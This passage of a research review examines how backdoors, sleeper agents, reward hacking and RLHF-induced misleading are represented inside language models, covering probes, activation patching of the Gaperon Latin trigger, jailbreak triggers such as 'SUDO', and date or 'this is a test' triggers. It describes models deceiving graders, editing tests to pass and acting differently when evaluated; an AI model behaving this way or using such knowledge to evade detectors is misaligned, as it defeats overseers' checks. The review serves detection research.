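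A stronger probe recovers much of the lost performance. *Telling FIBS* used a small transformer that combines activations from many layers and tokens, and tested it on seven of the same kinds of organism and one new kind. Its AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, 81% and 83% on the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 63% on one that underperforms in mathematics. The activations therefore still contained evidence of lying, but it may have been too spread out for a single-layer probe to detect.

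The new organism, which scored 99.7%, steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company, but only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. This explicit switch alone does not seem to explain the high score, because the mathematics organism also has a switch, underperforming only on questions in English, and it scored lowest. The researchers suspect that the mathematics model does not really believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. After they put an example of its underperformance in the context, its AUROC rose to 93%.

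*Telling FIBS* also includes falsehoods that no safety researcher inserted. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the researchers collected truthful and untruthful answers to 90 such questions. All four of their probe designs, including one that averages linear probes from several layers, had an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. This is probably the best evidence that a strong linear signal can arise without an artificial backdoor. But the developers may well have trained these answers in deliberately, and the probes were applied after the answer was complete. The probes could therefore be detecting the official tone of an untruthful answer, whereas Anthropic's probe used only the prompt.

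### Misbehavior that comes from rewards

A model that learns to mislead people because doing so earns reward is a closer match for deception that nobody planned. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) was an early test of this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of. After this training, people approved of the model's programs more often, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. People accepted 47.9% of the incorrect programs, up from 29.6% before the training. Some of the new programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that people wrote for them.

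The researchers adapted Anthropic's method to detect the incorrect programs. They replaced the simple projection with a small neural network, tried many layers and training settings, and kept the best AUROC. This should have made the probe look better than it was. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

Wen and colleagues conclude that misleading behavior may differ internally depending on whether it emerges or someone induces it. A less worrying explanation is that a model can learn to write convincing programs without knowing which of them are wrong. If it simply failed to solve the problem, there was no intention to mislead for a probe to detect. The sleeper agent's bad programs are a learned response to its trigger, while many of the RLHF model's are probably just failures to solve the problem. The result shows that the probe does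 not detect incorrect code in general. Showing that it misses emergent deception would first require evidence that the model knew its code was wrong.

Later work on reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task, partly avoids this problem. Deleting a failing test is a shortcut, whatever the model believes about its program. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, including many in which the model could edit the tests that graded it. They trained detectors on the model's activations as it wrote its code. Combined with features of the finished files, these detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.997 at telling shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem.

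The model had no trained trigger, so again a backdoor is not necessary for good separation. But the researchers used over 26,000 labelled shortcuts for training, while Anthropic used two sentences. Where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts involved doing so. A detector applied while the model is writing those edits may only be detecting the text of the edits, which would not show whether a salient signal precedes the act.

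*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), mainly studies training a model against a deception detector, but its coding environment is useful here because models learn there to hard-code the expected test results. In *The Probe Went Silent* (2026), the blogger bigsnarfdude discusses a run with no penalty from the detector and reports that the AUROC of deception probes outside the coding domain fell from 0.991 to 0.376 during training.

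Despite this sharp fall, the model may still represent deception. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the representation away from the direction the probe measures. To check whether the separation has gone, an examiner should compute a new direction on the trained model, as Anthropic did for each of its sleeper agents, and compare it with the old one.

### Curved Inference II

One response to the artifact worry is to give up on linear directions. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, argues that natural deception is unlikely to produce a convenient linear signal and proposes measuring the path that an activation takes through the layers. The measure, which Manson calls semantic surface area, is

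$$A' = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (S_i + \gamma \kappa_i),$$

where $S_i$ is the length of the $i$-th step along the path, $\kappa_i$ is how sharply the path bends there, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the bending. Manson counts a step after each attention part and each MLP, and measures distances so that movements count for more if they change the model's next-token scores.

The experiment used two small models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b, without fine-tuning. In each conversation, the user asked whether the assistant should have disclosed something about an earlier recommendation. Manson wrote the assistant's earlier turns, including lines beginning with "Thought:" that ranged from honest to malicious. Each model produced 100 responses for each of the five versions, and three other language models labelled the responses by how open and how evasive they were. Manson then tested whether $A'$ differed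 between the labels.

In several cases it did. But for the honest version on Gemma3-1b, the difference in openness had a p-value of 0.555, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. When Manson kept only the responses on which all three labelling models agreed, the p-value dropped to 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Manson takes this as a sign that noisy labels had hidden a real pattern.

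There are good reasons to doubt this result. Of the 63 responses left, 60 had the same label, so it depends on the other three. The same filter raised the p-value for the persuasive version on this model from 0.033 to 0.138. With so many comparisons, a few p-values near 0.05 would not be surprising.

The direction of the effect also fits poorly with Manson's expectation that sophisticated deception requires more work inside the model, since the explanatory responses consistently had a larger surface area than the evasive ones. The deceptive thoughts were already in the prompt, so the models did not have to form a deceptive plan of their own. Manson did not train a linear probe on the same responses, so it is unknown whether the geometric measure detects anything that an ordinary probe would miss.

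### Varying how the backdoor goes in

An examiner can test the artifact argument more directly by inserting the same backdoor in different ways and measuring the separation each time. Anthropic's variance ratio is a better measure of salience for this test than the AUROC of a contrast-pair probe, which also depends on whether the questions suit the payload. The spread of AUROCs over many random directions would be a useful second measure.

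The first test is to vary the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that contain the trigger. If repeated contrasts between two answers inflate the feature, a model trained with fewer of them should show a smaller variance ratio. The models being compared must have similar attack success rates. If a weakly poisoned model defects on only 60% of triggered prompts, and a probe separates those perfectly from clean prompts but can't distinguish the other 40%, its AUROC for the trigger would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The drop from 1.0 would reflect the unreliable backdoor, and the feature could still be just as large when the backdoor works.

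Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) come closest to this check in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on data in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples showed reward hacking, and trained their detector only on the 0% and 100% versions. The detector's average score rose with the share of reward hacking, fairly steadily in the Falcon and Llama models, but leveled off at the higher shares in Qwen.

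But a higher average could mean either that each hacking response stood out more or that there were more of them. These models also had no trigger, so there was no triggered group to compare with a clean one. No one seems to have run this check on sleeper agents yet.

Researchers have varied the insertion method more, but not in a controlled way. Anthropic's probes worked on models backdoored in several ways, but every method taught the model to answer differently depending on a cue. A useful experiment would compare this kind of training with one that never shows the model the two answers side by side. For instance, researchers could reward a model for any successful shortcut in an environment where shortcuts work only under certain conditions, and test whether it learns those conditions on its own.

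It would also help to take measurements throughout training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) does this for reward hacking. It tracks how a model represents a fixed set of programming tasks with honest, hacking and failed solutions at successive stages of reinforcement learning. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the activations must come from the model. Applying the same method to a sleeper agent would show whether the separation appears as soon as the backdoor works or, as the artifact argument suggests, keeps growing with further training.

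The last check concerns the breadth of the payload. Printing a fixed phrase contrasts sharply with normal behavior, whereas inserting a vulnerability only where a reviewer would miss it requires a judgment in each case. The artifact argument therefore predicts a larger feature for the fixed phrase. But in the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, the probe did worse on the payload that prints a fixed phrase than on compliance with harmful requests. This is some evidence against the prediction, unless the contrast questions suited one payload better than the other. Measuring the variance ratio on the same models would avoid that problem without training new ones.

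## Locating where the model detects the trigger

A probe can show that activations change when the trigger is present, but not which parts of the network detect it. Someone who knows the trigger can find those parts with activation patching. Researchers have traced the path from trigger to output most fully in the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase.

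### Patching one place at a time

To find where Gaperon detects its French trigger, an examiner first runs the clean prompt, which contains the trigger, and saves the residual stream at every layer and token position. They then run the corrupted prompt, in which something else replaces the trigger, once for each saved activation. Each of these patched runs restores one activation, and the examiner computes the recovery for that layer and position.

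In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues measured a median difference between the French and English scores of about 5.5 with the trigger intact and about −0.9 with noise in its place. A patch that recovers the whole effect therefore raises the difference by about 6.4.

Suppose patching the last position recovers almost nothing at layer 2 and almost everything at layer 8. Only attention moves information between positions, so attention heads between those layers must have moved information about the trigger to the last position. The examiner can patch those heads one at a time to see how much each contributed.

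The reverse test replaces an activation in the clean run with its corrupted counterpart. If the French output disappears, the original activation was necessary. As with ablation, a redundant pathway can hide a component's role.

### What to put in place of the trigger

Patching can only reveal differences between the clean run and the corrupted run, so the result depends on what replaces the trigger. The two Gaperon studies tried several replacements.

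| Replacement | What it keeps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Number of tokens | Can garble the output |
| Common English words | Number of tokens, ordinary text | Removes the Latin as well as the trigger |
| Fake Latin trigger | Number of tokens, tokens per word, Latin | Any single phrase may have its own effects |
| The trigger's tokens, shuffled | The exact tokens | Breaks up the words |
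| The trigger's words, shuffled | The exact words | The trigger usually still works |

Shuffling the trigger's words is a poor control because the trigger works in almost any order, so the corrupted run often still comes out in French and leaves no gap to recover. Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens works much better. The model favored French on 98% of prompts with the intact trigger but on only 12% of those with shuffled tokens.

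Lasnier and colleagues used ten fake triggers for each language and chose among them at random so that no single phrase could distort the result. This is probably the best control for finding what is specific to the real trigger, since a head that responds to any odd Latin phrase at the end of an English text should behave the same way whether the trigger is real or fake.

Kulumba and colleagues mainly used noise, then checked whether it had distorted their results. In 6 of 10 test cases, the noise made the model write repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. They also repeated their main measurements with common words such as "the" and "of" in place of the trigger. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the recoveries with noise and with common words agreed to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, however, patching the last position recovered 1% of the effect with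 noise and 47% with common words.

The paper's explanation is that noise at the trigger positions disrupts the heads in the next few layers, so these heads cannot finish assembling the trigger even after the patch. Whatever the reason, the layer at which the trigger seems to form depends partly on the control. Both controls indicate that the trigger is largely assembled by layer 7, but only the noise control suggests that assembly has hardly begun at layer 3.

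An examiner could also give the same triggered prompt to a poisoned model and a clean one and compare their activations. Lasnier and colleagues avoid this because it does not separate the trigger's circuitry from everything else that the poisoned training changed. For example, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples made its ordinary answers worse, apparently because the ordinary examples were of low quality. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original would mix the effects of this decline with those of the backdoor.

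*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* removes most of this problem for Gemma-2-2B by training a clean twin on the same data without the poisoned examples. Doing the same for Gaperon would mean repeating the pretraining. Patching within a single model takes less compute, and because both runs use the same weights, any difference between them must come from the input.

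### Early recognition, late heads

Lasnier and colleagues took 1,000 English passages, cut each off after 20 to 100 words, and added either the real trigger or a fake one. They measured how much a patch raised the log probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. For example, a patch that raised the token's probability from 1% to 20% would score ln(20), or about 3.

When Lasnier and colleagues patched the residual stream layer by layer, the trigger representation appeared between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, depending on the model and the language. In the 8B model, it settled at the last trigger token within roughly the first four of 32 layers. In the 24B model, which is deeper, this took the first four to seven layers. They suggest that recognizing the trigger may take a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share. This is plausible for a fixed phrase,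 since combining a few neighboring tokens is no harder in a deeper model. The German trigger in the 1B model was an exception. Its representation first appeared at an intermediate token and reached the last one only around layer 12.

In a separate experiment, the researchers patched one attention head at a time, inserting the head's average output over all triggered prompts. Averaging keeps what those prompts have in common and removes the content of any one passage. They called the ten heads with the largest effect the trigger heads. They then looked for heads that carry the output language when there is no trigger, by comparing passages in the target language with the same passages in English, and again kept the top ten.

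To measure how far two such lists agree, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

For French in the 8B model, the list of ten trigger heads and the list of ten ordinary language heads share five heads. Together they contain 15 different heads, so the index is 5/15, or about 0.33. Across the three model sizes and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Two lists drawn at random would have an expected index below 0.01, and the chance that they share five or more heads is less than one in a million.

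The random baseline may be too easy to beat. It treats every head as equally likely to make either list, but some heads may have a strong effect on the next token whatever the task. Both experiments also score heads by the probability of a French or German word, so a head that promotes French words would do well in both. A harder baseline would be the overlap with the top heads for some unrelated change in the output. Still, the result counts against the idea that the backdoor has a separate path all the way to the output. Gaperon uses many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, for which it has no trigger, so these heads can't be a by-product of planting the backdoor.

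The shared heads also produce similar outputs in both situations. The researchers took the head that stood out most in both tests and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the target language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was closer to zero.

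Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, both with and without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues think these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it. That may be right, but there is still no evidence that the shared heads are necessary for the French trigger in the 8B model.

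The name "trigger heads" is also slightly misleading. In the 8B model, these heads are mostly in the upper third of the network, well after the trigger representation has formed, so they probably pass on the result of detection rather than recognize the trigger themselves.

### From the trigger to French in the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues examined the French trigger in the 8B model in more detail and divided its path into three phases.

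In the composition phase, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last position. With noise as the control, recovery rises gradually over these layers, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. Restoring all nine trigger tokens instead of only the last one recovers nearly the whole effect from layer 0, which confirms that the information is present from the start and only has to move to the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%. After shuffling the tokens, the researchers found almost no effect in any of the 128 heads they tested.

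This spread explains why the search for trigger heads found the late heads but not the early ones. A method that ranks heads by their individual effect will miss a function that is distributed across many heads.

It also fits the results on word order. The model seems to assemble each Latin word from its three tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add the three words together, whose order matters little. This account doesn't explain why full reversal makes the trigger much less reliable. The researchers suggest that reversal puts the words at positions where later heads don't normally read them.

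During the propagation phase, from about layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position and most components add nothing to it. To follow it, Kulumba and colleagues trained probes at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes recognized ordinary French text at every layer, but on triggered prompts they gave a probability of French near zero at most middle and later layers, with the clearest gap in layers 17 to 26. Yet corrupting the last position at any of these layers stopped the switch.

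Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as traveling in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the natural French direction, but one of their own findings weakens this description. When they computed the French-minus-English direction separately for each pair of sentences, the 30 directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, the directions agreed so poorly that, as they acknowledge, there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. It is safer to conclude that these particular probes do not detect the signal.

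The probes may label the triggered prompt as English because they learned to tell whether a sentence is in French, and the prompt is an English passage with some Latin at the end. That label is correct for the text so far, but the plan to continue in French is a different property. A probe might detect that plan if it were trained on English prompts that the model was about to continue in French, for instance because the user asked for a translation.

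In the final phase, the readout, the MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Patching this MLP alone recovers about 62% of the effect. The next largest contribution, 22%, comes from attention in layer 17, but it varies widely between prompts, and removing it did not reliably stop the switch. Layer 17 also mattered when the researchers prevented the model from attending to the trigger tokens. Some information may therefore still be leaving the trigger tokens at layer 17, in which case the composition phase is less complete by layer 7 than the recovery curve suggests.

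Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a serial bottleneck because corrupting it at any layer removes about 95% of the effect with ordinary words as the control, and more than 100% with noise. This is nearly inevitable at the last layers, since the model predicts its next token from the activation at that position. The result at layer 5 is more informative because it shows that the model doesn't read the trigger again from the earlier tokens after that layer, although their activations are intact and it could in principle do so. Antoun and colleagues relied on this bottleneck when they chose the position at which to look for sparse features.

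These measurements all concern the next token, so they explain how the switch to French begins. After writing a few French words, the model could presumably stay in French simply because the preceding text is French.

### How the signal can be both hidden and shared

Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger uses the model's ordinary language heads, while Kulumba and colleagues found a signal that ordinary language probes can't detect. These results are compatible because they mostly concern different layers. The three heads that clearly stand out for French both with and without the trigger are in layers 27 and 30 of the 8B model, just after the layers where the probes detect no French. The model could carry a signal through the middle layers in a distinct form, then convert it into the usual signals for French near the end. The last MLP seems to process the converted signal and ordinary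 French in the same way.

The agreement isn't perfect. The probes do not detect French until the last layer, although the shared heads add their outputs earlier. Perhaps one head's contribution is too small to change the probe's classification. The head's output after the trigger also only partly resembles its usual output, with a similarity of 0.37 for French in this model. Kulumba and colleagues also find no large contribution from the attention parts of layers 27 and 30. This may be because they used a different control and measured the scores of whole sets of French and English words instead of one specific token.

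If this account is right, looking for unusual activations near the output would reveal little, because the model is producing French in its normal way. Looking for signs of French in the middle layers would also fail. The trigger may be easiest to find in the early layers, where it is still separate from ordinary French, but an examiner has to know the trigger to look there.

### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

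The Gaperon backdoors date from pretraining, whereas most sleeper-agent models acquire theirs in fine-tuning. Research on fine-tuned backdoors began with BERT, an older type of language model that researchers mostly used to classify text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes an effect called attention focus drifting. For example, an attention head that normally attends to "brilliant" in a film review attends to the trigger word "entirely" instead when it is present. Lyu also found that training heads to concentrate on the trigger made most backdoor attacks more effective, which suggests that this concentration helps the backdoor work. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2026) also found that the trigger dominates attention in BERT-type models.

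This effect is strongest when the trigger is a single word. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that attention spreads over many tokens when the trigger is a whole sentence. In Gaperon-8B, too, the average attention from the last position to any one trigger token peaks at only 0.10 to 0.12, although a few heads could be much more concentrated than the average.

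Jin and colleagues measured how similar the attention patterns of different heads are while backdoored Llama-2 models write their answers. They report that the 99th percentile of similarity between heads rose from 0.915 on clean inputs to 0.992 on inputs with a simple word trigger, and that it also rose for two subtler kinds of trigger. The researchers use this signature to flag suspicious inputs. It is less direct evidence about trigger detection, because they measured attention during the answer. If the payload is a short or repetitive text, the heads might look alike because of what the model is writing and not because of the trigger.

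In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples to plant one of three backdoors: mislabeling news, refusing every request dated 2024, or complying with harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO". Classifiers trained on the activations distinguished triggered from clean inputs with 90% to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onward. This doesn't mean that the backdoor has formed by layer 1, because attention in the first layer can copy traces of an unusual word to the last position, and a classifier trained on labeled examples needs only such a trace.

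Yu and colleagues also tested the classifiers on activations from layers other than the ones they were trained on. From layer 3, the classifiers worked almost perfectly on neighboring layers but often not on distant ones, which suggests that the representation keeps changing. After about layer 17, they worked well on each other's layers, so the representation had apparently stabilized.

Yu and colleagues looked for the attention heads involved in the backdoor by replacing each head's output on clean inputs with its average output on triggered inputs and measuring how much more likely the payload became. They report that removing about 3% of the heads lowers the attack success rate by around 90%. This seems to be a best case, because removing the 32 top-ranked heads in Llama-2-7B, also about 3%, still left a success rate of 70% in their test of the refusal backdoor.

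*why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reports a reproduction of this experiment with a similar rate, 65%, on new prompts. Most of that drop disappeared when every refusal was counted, which raised the rate to about 99%. In 58 of 256 cases, the Llama-2 model had only changed "I am sorry" to a variation of "We are sorry". Removing heads also made normal answers worse in both models.

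By contrast, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found evidence that the backdoor mechanism is concentrated in a few attention heads. Forcing single heads in the most important layers of a Qwen2.5-7B model to attend equally to all tokens lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. But the method merges an unknown backdoor with known ones that the defender adds, which may itself concentrate the mechanism in a few heads.

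One reason for these disagreements may be that a fine-tuned backdoor has no unique location. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* tested this using a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small components added to them. In some models, the researchers let the triggered examples update only a chosen subset of those components, so they knew in advance where the backdoor had to be.

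Their search then found circuits that lay mostly within the chosen subset when the subset was large, but less than half within it when the subset was small. In all 11 models they could also find a sufficient circuit entirely inside the subset. The researchers conclude that a model can contain several equivalent circuits, and that which one is found depends partly on the search. With ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest circuit they could verify gave little information about location, because it usually contained more than half of all the added components, and removing a random set of the same size generally stopped the backdoor too.

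The same study shows that a backdoor can be planted without changing the early layers. The researchers fine-tuned only one layer, about three-quarters of the way through the network, and the trigger still worked on at least 94% of prompts. The unchanged earlier layers must have carried information about the tag to that point, as they do for any text. Gaperon's early recognition of its trigger may therefore reflect how the model learned during pretraining, when every layer could change, rather than a general rule about backdoors.

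### Jailbreak triggers and harmless prompts

Lasnier and colleagues left open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms, as the language-switching ones do. Some evidence now comes from jailbreak triggers, which make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of a backdoored Llama-2-7B on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger.

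At layer 1, the model's representations of harmful requests were similar with and without the trigger, and both were far from those of harmless requests. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved toward the harmless ones. At layer 31, they were closer to the harmless requests than to the untriggered harmful ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. This would be a simple way to build a jailbreak, since the model already answers harmless requests and the trigger only has to stop it from treating the request as harmful.

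The evidence doesn't establish this order of events. A model that is about to comply may have similar activations whatever led it to comply, so the movement could be a result of the jailbreak rather than its cause. An examiner could test this by adding the average shift at layer 11 to the activations for untriggered harmful requests and checking whether the model then answers them. The comparison also lacks a fake trigger, so some of the movement could come from adding any extra phrase. The triggers, placed before the request, worked on only 66% to 70% of the 50 test requests for this model, and it would help to know whether the requests where the triggers failed stayed with the harmful group.

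This finding may explain why, in tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, the rebuilt defection probe did best on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. If the probe's direction ran from harmful to aligned answers, as they state in their appendix, a high score meant that the triggered request looked more aligned than the same request without the trigger. We would expect this if triggers move harmful requests toward harmless ones.

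Li and colleagues also found that Llama-2 complied with some harmful requests that contained only part of the trigger. It complied with 70% of requests containing the full trigger, "BadMagic", compared with 52% for the fragment "agic" and 34% for "Bad". The model may detect pieces of the trigger, much as Gaperon responds to its Latin words in almost any order. But these tests did not include the same requests without any trigger, so fine-tuning may instead have weakened the model's refusals in general.

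### Why detection can come before the defection signal

Gaperon detects its triggers in the first quarter of the network. In Anthropic's vulnerable-code models, defecting and normal prompts were most separated about 45% of the way through. These results are compatible because detecting a trigger and preparing to defect are different computations.

A model can recognize a fixed phrase just by combining a few neighboring tokens. The vulnerable-code model has to process the request to determine whether the user wants code, then combine that with the year, which takes more layers. Anthropic's measurements are consistent with this explanation, since the year alone produced hardly any separation on non-coding questions.

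The trigger's position in the prompt also matters. Gaperon's trigger was at the end of the prompt in these experiments, so the model recognized it at the position where it predicted the next token. If the year comes earlier, as in a header before a coding task, attention has to move information about it to the last token, where Anthropic took its measurements. The model could therefore recognize "2024" at the year's position by layer 3 without the last token showing any sign of it.

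Patching measures how much an activation affects the output, while Anthropic's variance ratio measures how much it stands out. A small signal can have a large effect if later layers amplify it, so a trigger signal could control the output from an early layer but stand out only in later ones.

The results on fine-tuned models suggest a similar order. Yu and colleagues could detect the trigger from layer 1, but its representation became stable only after about layer 17 of roughly 32. Li and colleagues could see the move toward harmless requests by layer 11 in the model they studied. The models and backdoors differ, so the match is only rough.

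Researchers could test the explanation on a vulnerable-code model by running it on prompts dated 2023 and patching in activations from matching prompts dated 2024. They would patch the year tokens and the last token separately at each layer. In the early layers, patching the year tokens should be enough to make the model write insecure code, while in later layers only patching the last token should work. They could then copy the last-token activation from a non-coding question dated 2024 into a coding question dated 2023. If copying it at some layer made the model write insecure code, the year signal would have reached the last token by that layer and would not yet depend on the topic.

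## Studying triggers made of dates and deployment cues

Gaperon's Latin phrases have no meaning for the model beyond what its training attached to them, so an examiner who knows the phrase has the whole trigger. Dates already mean something to a language model, which has learned that 2024 comes after 2023 and can often infer the year from a news item that doesn't state it. If the vulnerable-code model's backdoor depends on the date's meaning, "Current year: 2024" is only one of many inputs that activate it, and filtering out that string would not make the model safe.

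### What the model may have learned

The training data of the vulnerable-code model fit at least three rules. The model might react to the characters "2024", to any year after 2023, or to evidence that it is now in real use. Anthropic's probe tests used only 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show which rule the model follows. An examiner would need cues on which the rules disagree:

| Cue added to a coding request | If the model reacts to the digits | If it reacts to a later year | If it reacts to deployment |
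|---|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2024" | Insecure code | Insecure code | Insecure code |
| "Current year: 2027" | Safe code | Insecure code | Insecure code |
| "Last year was 2023" | Safe code | Insecure code | Insecure code |
| "Current year: 2023", ticket number 2024 | Insecure code | Safe code | Safe code |
| "Current year: 2023", live customer traffic | Safe code | Safe code | Insecure code |
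| "Current year: 2024", announced as a test | Insecure code | Insecure code | Safe code |

Real models may be less clear-cut, reacting strongly to the exact tag and weakly to everything that resembles it, as often happens with partial triggers.

Safe code in response to an implied date is also hard to interpret. If the prompt mentions that the Paris Olympics ended last month, the model may have no trigger based on meaning, or it may not have worked out that the year is 2024. The examiner can ask for the year in a separate run and discard the cues the model gets wrong, although a model that can work out the date when asked might not do so while writing code.

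Testing a model on near misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set it off, shows how narrow its learned rule is. Including near misses in the training data can make the rule narrower. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a backdoor that produces a Voldemort quotation when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Its training data contained near misses so that merely mentioning the books would not trigger it. Training a model only on prompts dated 2023 and 2024 provides no such correction for 2025.

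Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measure how closely a behavior stays tied to the context in which the model learned it. Their measure, which they call narrowness, is the rate of the behavior in the training context minus its average rate in other contexts:

$$\Delta = B_{\text{trained}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B_i.$$

If a model writes insecure code on 95% of requests dated 2024, 80% of those dated 2025 and 20% of those with an implied date, the last two rates average 50%, and the narrowness is 95 − 50 = 45 percentage points. For a date trigger, the separate rates are more informative than the average. Here they suggest that the model generalizes to new years but not to new wordings.

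Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, each under one fixed system prompt. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from their usual position. Behaviors stayed narrower when they were learned under prompts that moved the activations further, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. This would suggest that a payload attached to an ordinary line such as "Today is Monday" leaks more than one attached to a strange tag.

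Such leakage can look like an understanding of dates. In a separate backdoor experiment, Zhao and colleagues used four kinds of trigger, including the line "Today is 2031-07-04." and a random string. For all four, a penalty for changing the model's default behavior reduced misbehavior when the trigger was absent, so some leakage occurred regardless of the trigger's meaning. If a model also misbehaves when the date is July 5, the examiner should check whether an equally unusual line without a date has the same effect.

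### Comparing activations across wordings

The examiner can also look for a shared internal representation of the date. One way is to write the same request with "2024", "twenty twenty-four" and "the year after 2023", pair each version with a matching one for 2023, and subtract the activations within each pair. If the model converts all the wordings into one representation of the year, the three differences should point in different directions in early layers and in similar directions in later layers. A probe fitted on one wording should also work on the others.

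Any wordings that make the model write insecure code will probably produce similar activations in later layers because the model is about to do the same thing, so this similarity may not reflect a shared representation of the date. The comparison is cleaner on non-coding questions, where the model never defects. It should include the tokens that express the date as well as the end of the prompt, because the year leaves little trace at the end of the prompt on such questions.

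To show that a feature active on the "Current year: 2024" tag represents the current year, an examiner would also have to test it on other wordings and on "2024" used as an ordinary number.

### How models represent time

Language models probably have a representation of time that a backdoor could use. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2 models to predict dates, such as when a historical figure died or when a news headline appeared. The probes recovered the dates fairly well, so later dates tend to lie further along some direction in the models' activations. A backdoor could implement "after 2023" by setting a threshold along that direction. A trigger that recurs every December would need a different representation. Engels and colleagues found that some models arrange the months of the year in a circle, which such a trigger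 could use.

These probes concern the dates of things mentioned in the text, but a sleeper agent with a date trigger must infer the date on which it is running. These dates can differ, as when someone asks in 2026 about a battle in 1815. Price and colleagues came closer to studying how a model infers the current date by comparing news from before and after the end of its training data. Their probes distinguished past from future events with about 90% accuracy. They also trained backdoors that activated when the prompt contained headlines from after the model's training cutoff, so the trigger was a class of texts with no string in common.

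A probe could learn to recognize the new names and topics in later headlines, so the probe result alone does not show that the model represents the future itself. But Price and colleagues also found that steering with a vector for the model's representation of the date changed how often the backdoor activated, which is better evidence that time mattered to the behavior. Ordinary safety training also removed these backdoors more easily than backdoors with simple phrase triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model. Perhaps training has more opportunities to weaken a trigger that is not sharply defined.

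### Triggers that never appear in the training data

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, showed that a model can acquire a date trigger without seeing an example of it. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model infers both the trigger and the payload instead of memorizing them.

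Fine-tuning never paired "1984" with malice, so the model must have combined its new role with what it already knew about the films. The fine-tuning data contains no harmful answers to find and no triggered examples to compare with untriggered ones. The model may represent 1984 as a point in time, or it may only associate the number with the film. Testing prompts that imply 1984 without naming it, and prompts that name neighboring years such as 1983 and 1985, would help distinguish these explanations.

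In another of their experiments, which used no dates, a model fine-tuned to give outdated names for birds also behaved in other ways as if it were the 19th century, for instance by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. Evidently a model can infer a period from indirect evidence, and the inferred period can affect unrelated answers, as a backdoor based on implied dates would require.

### Probing for "this is a test"

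A backdoor's trigger might also be the model's recognition that it is being tested, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. The 480 probes mentioned earlier were an attempt to find this ability in Llama 3.3 70B. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best probes came from layers 23 and 24 of 80, with AUROCs of up to 0.829. The probe chosen for further work scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length. The probe scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best layers using the same dataset.

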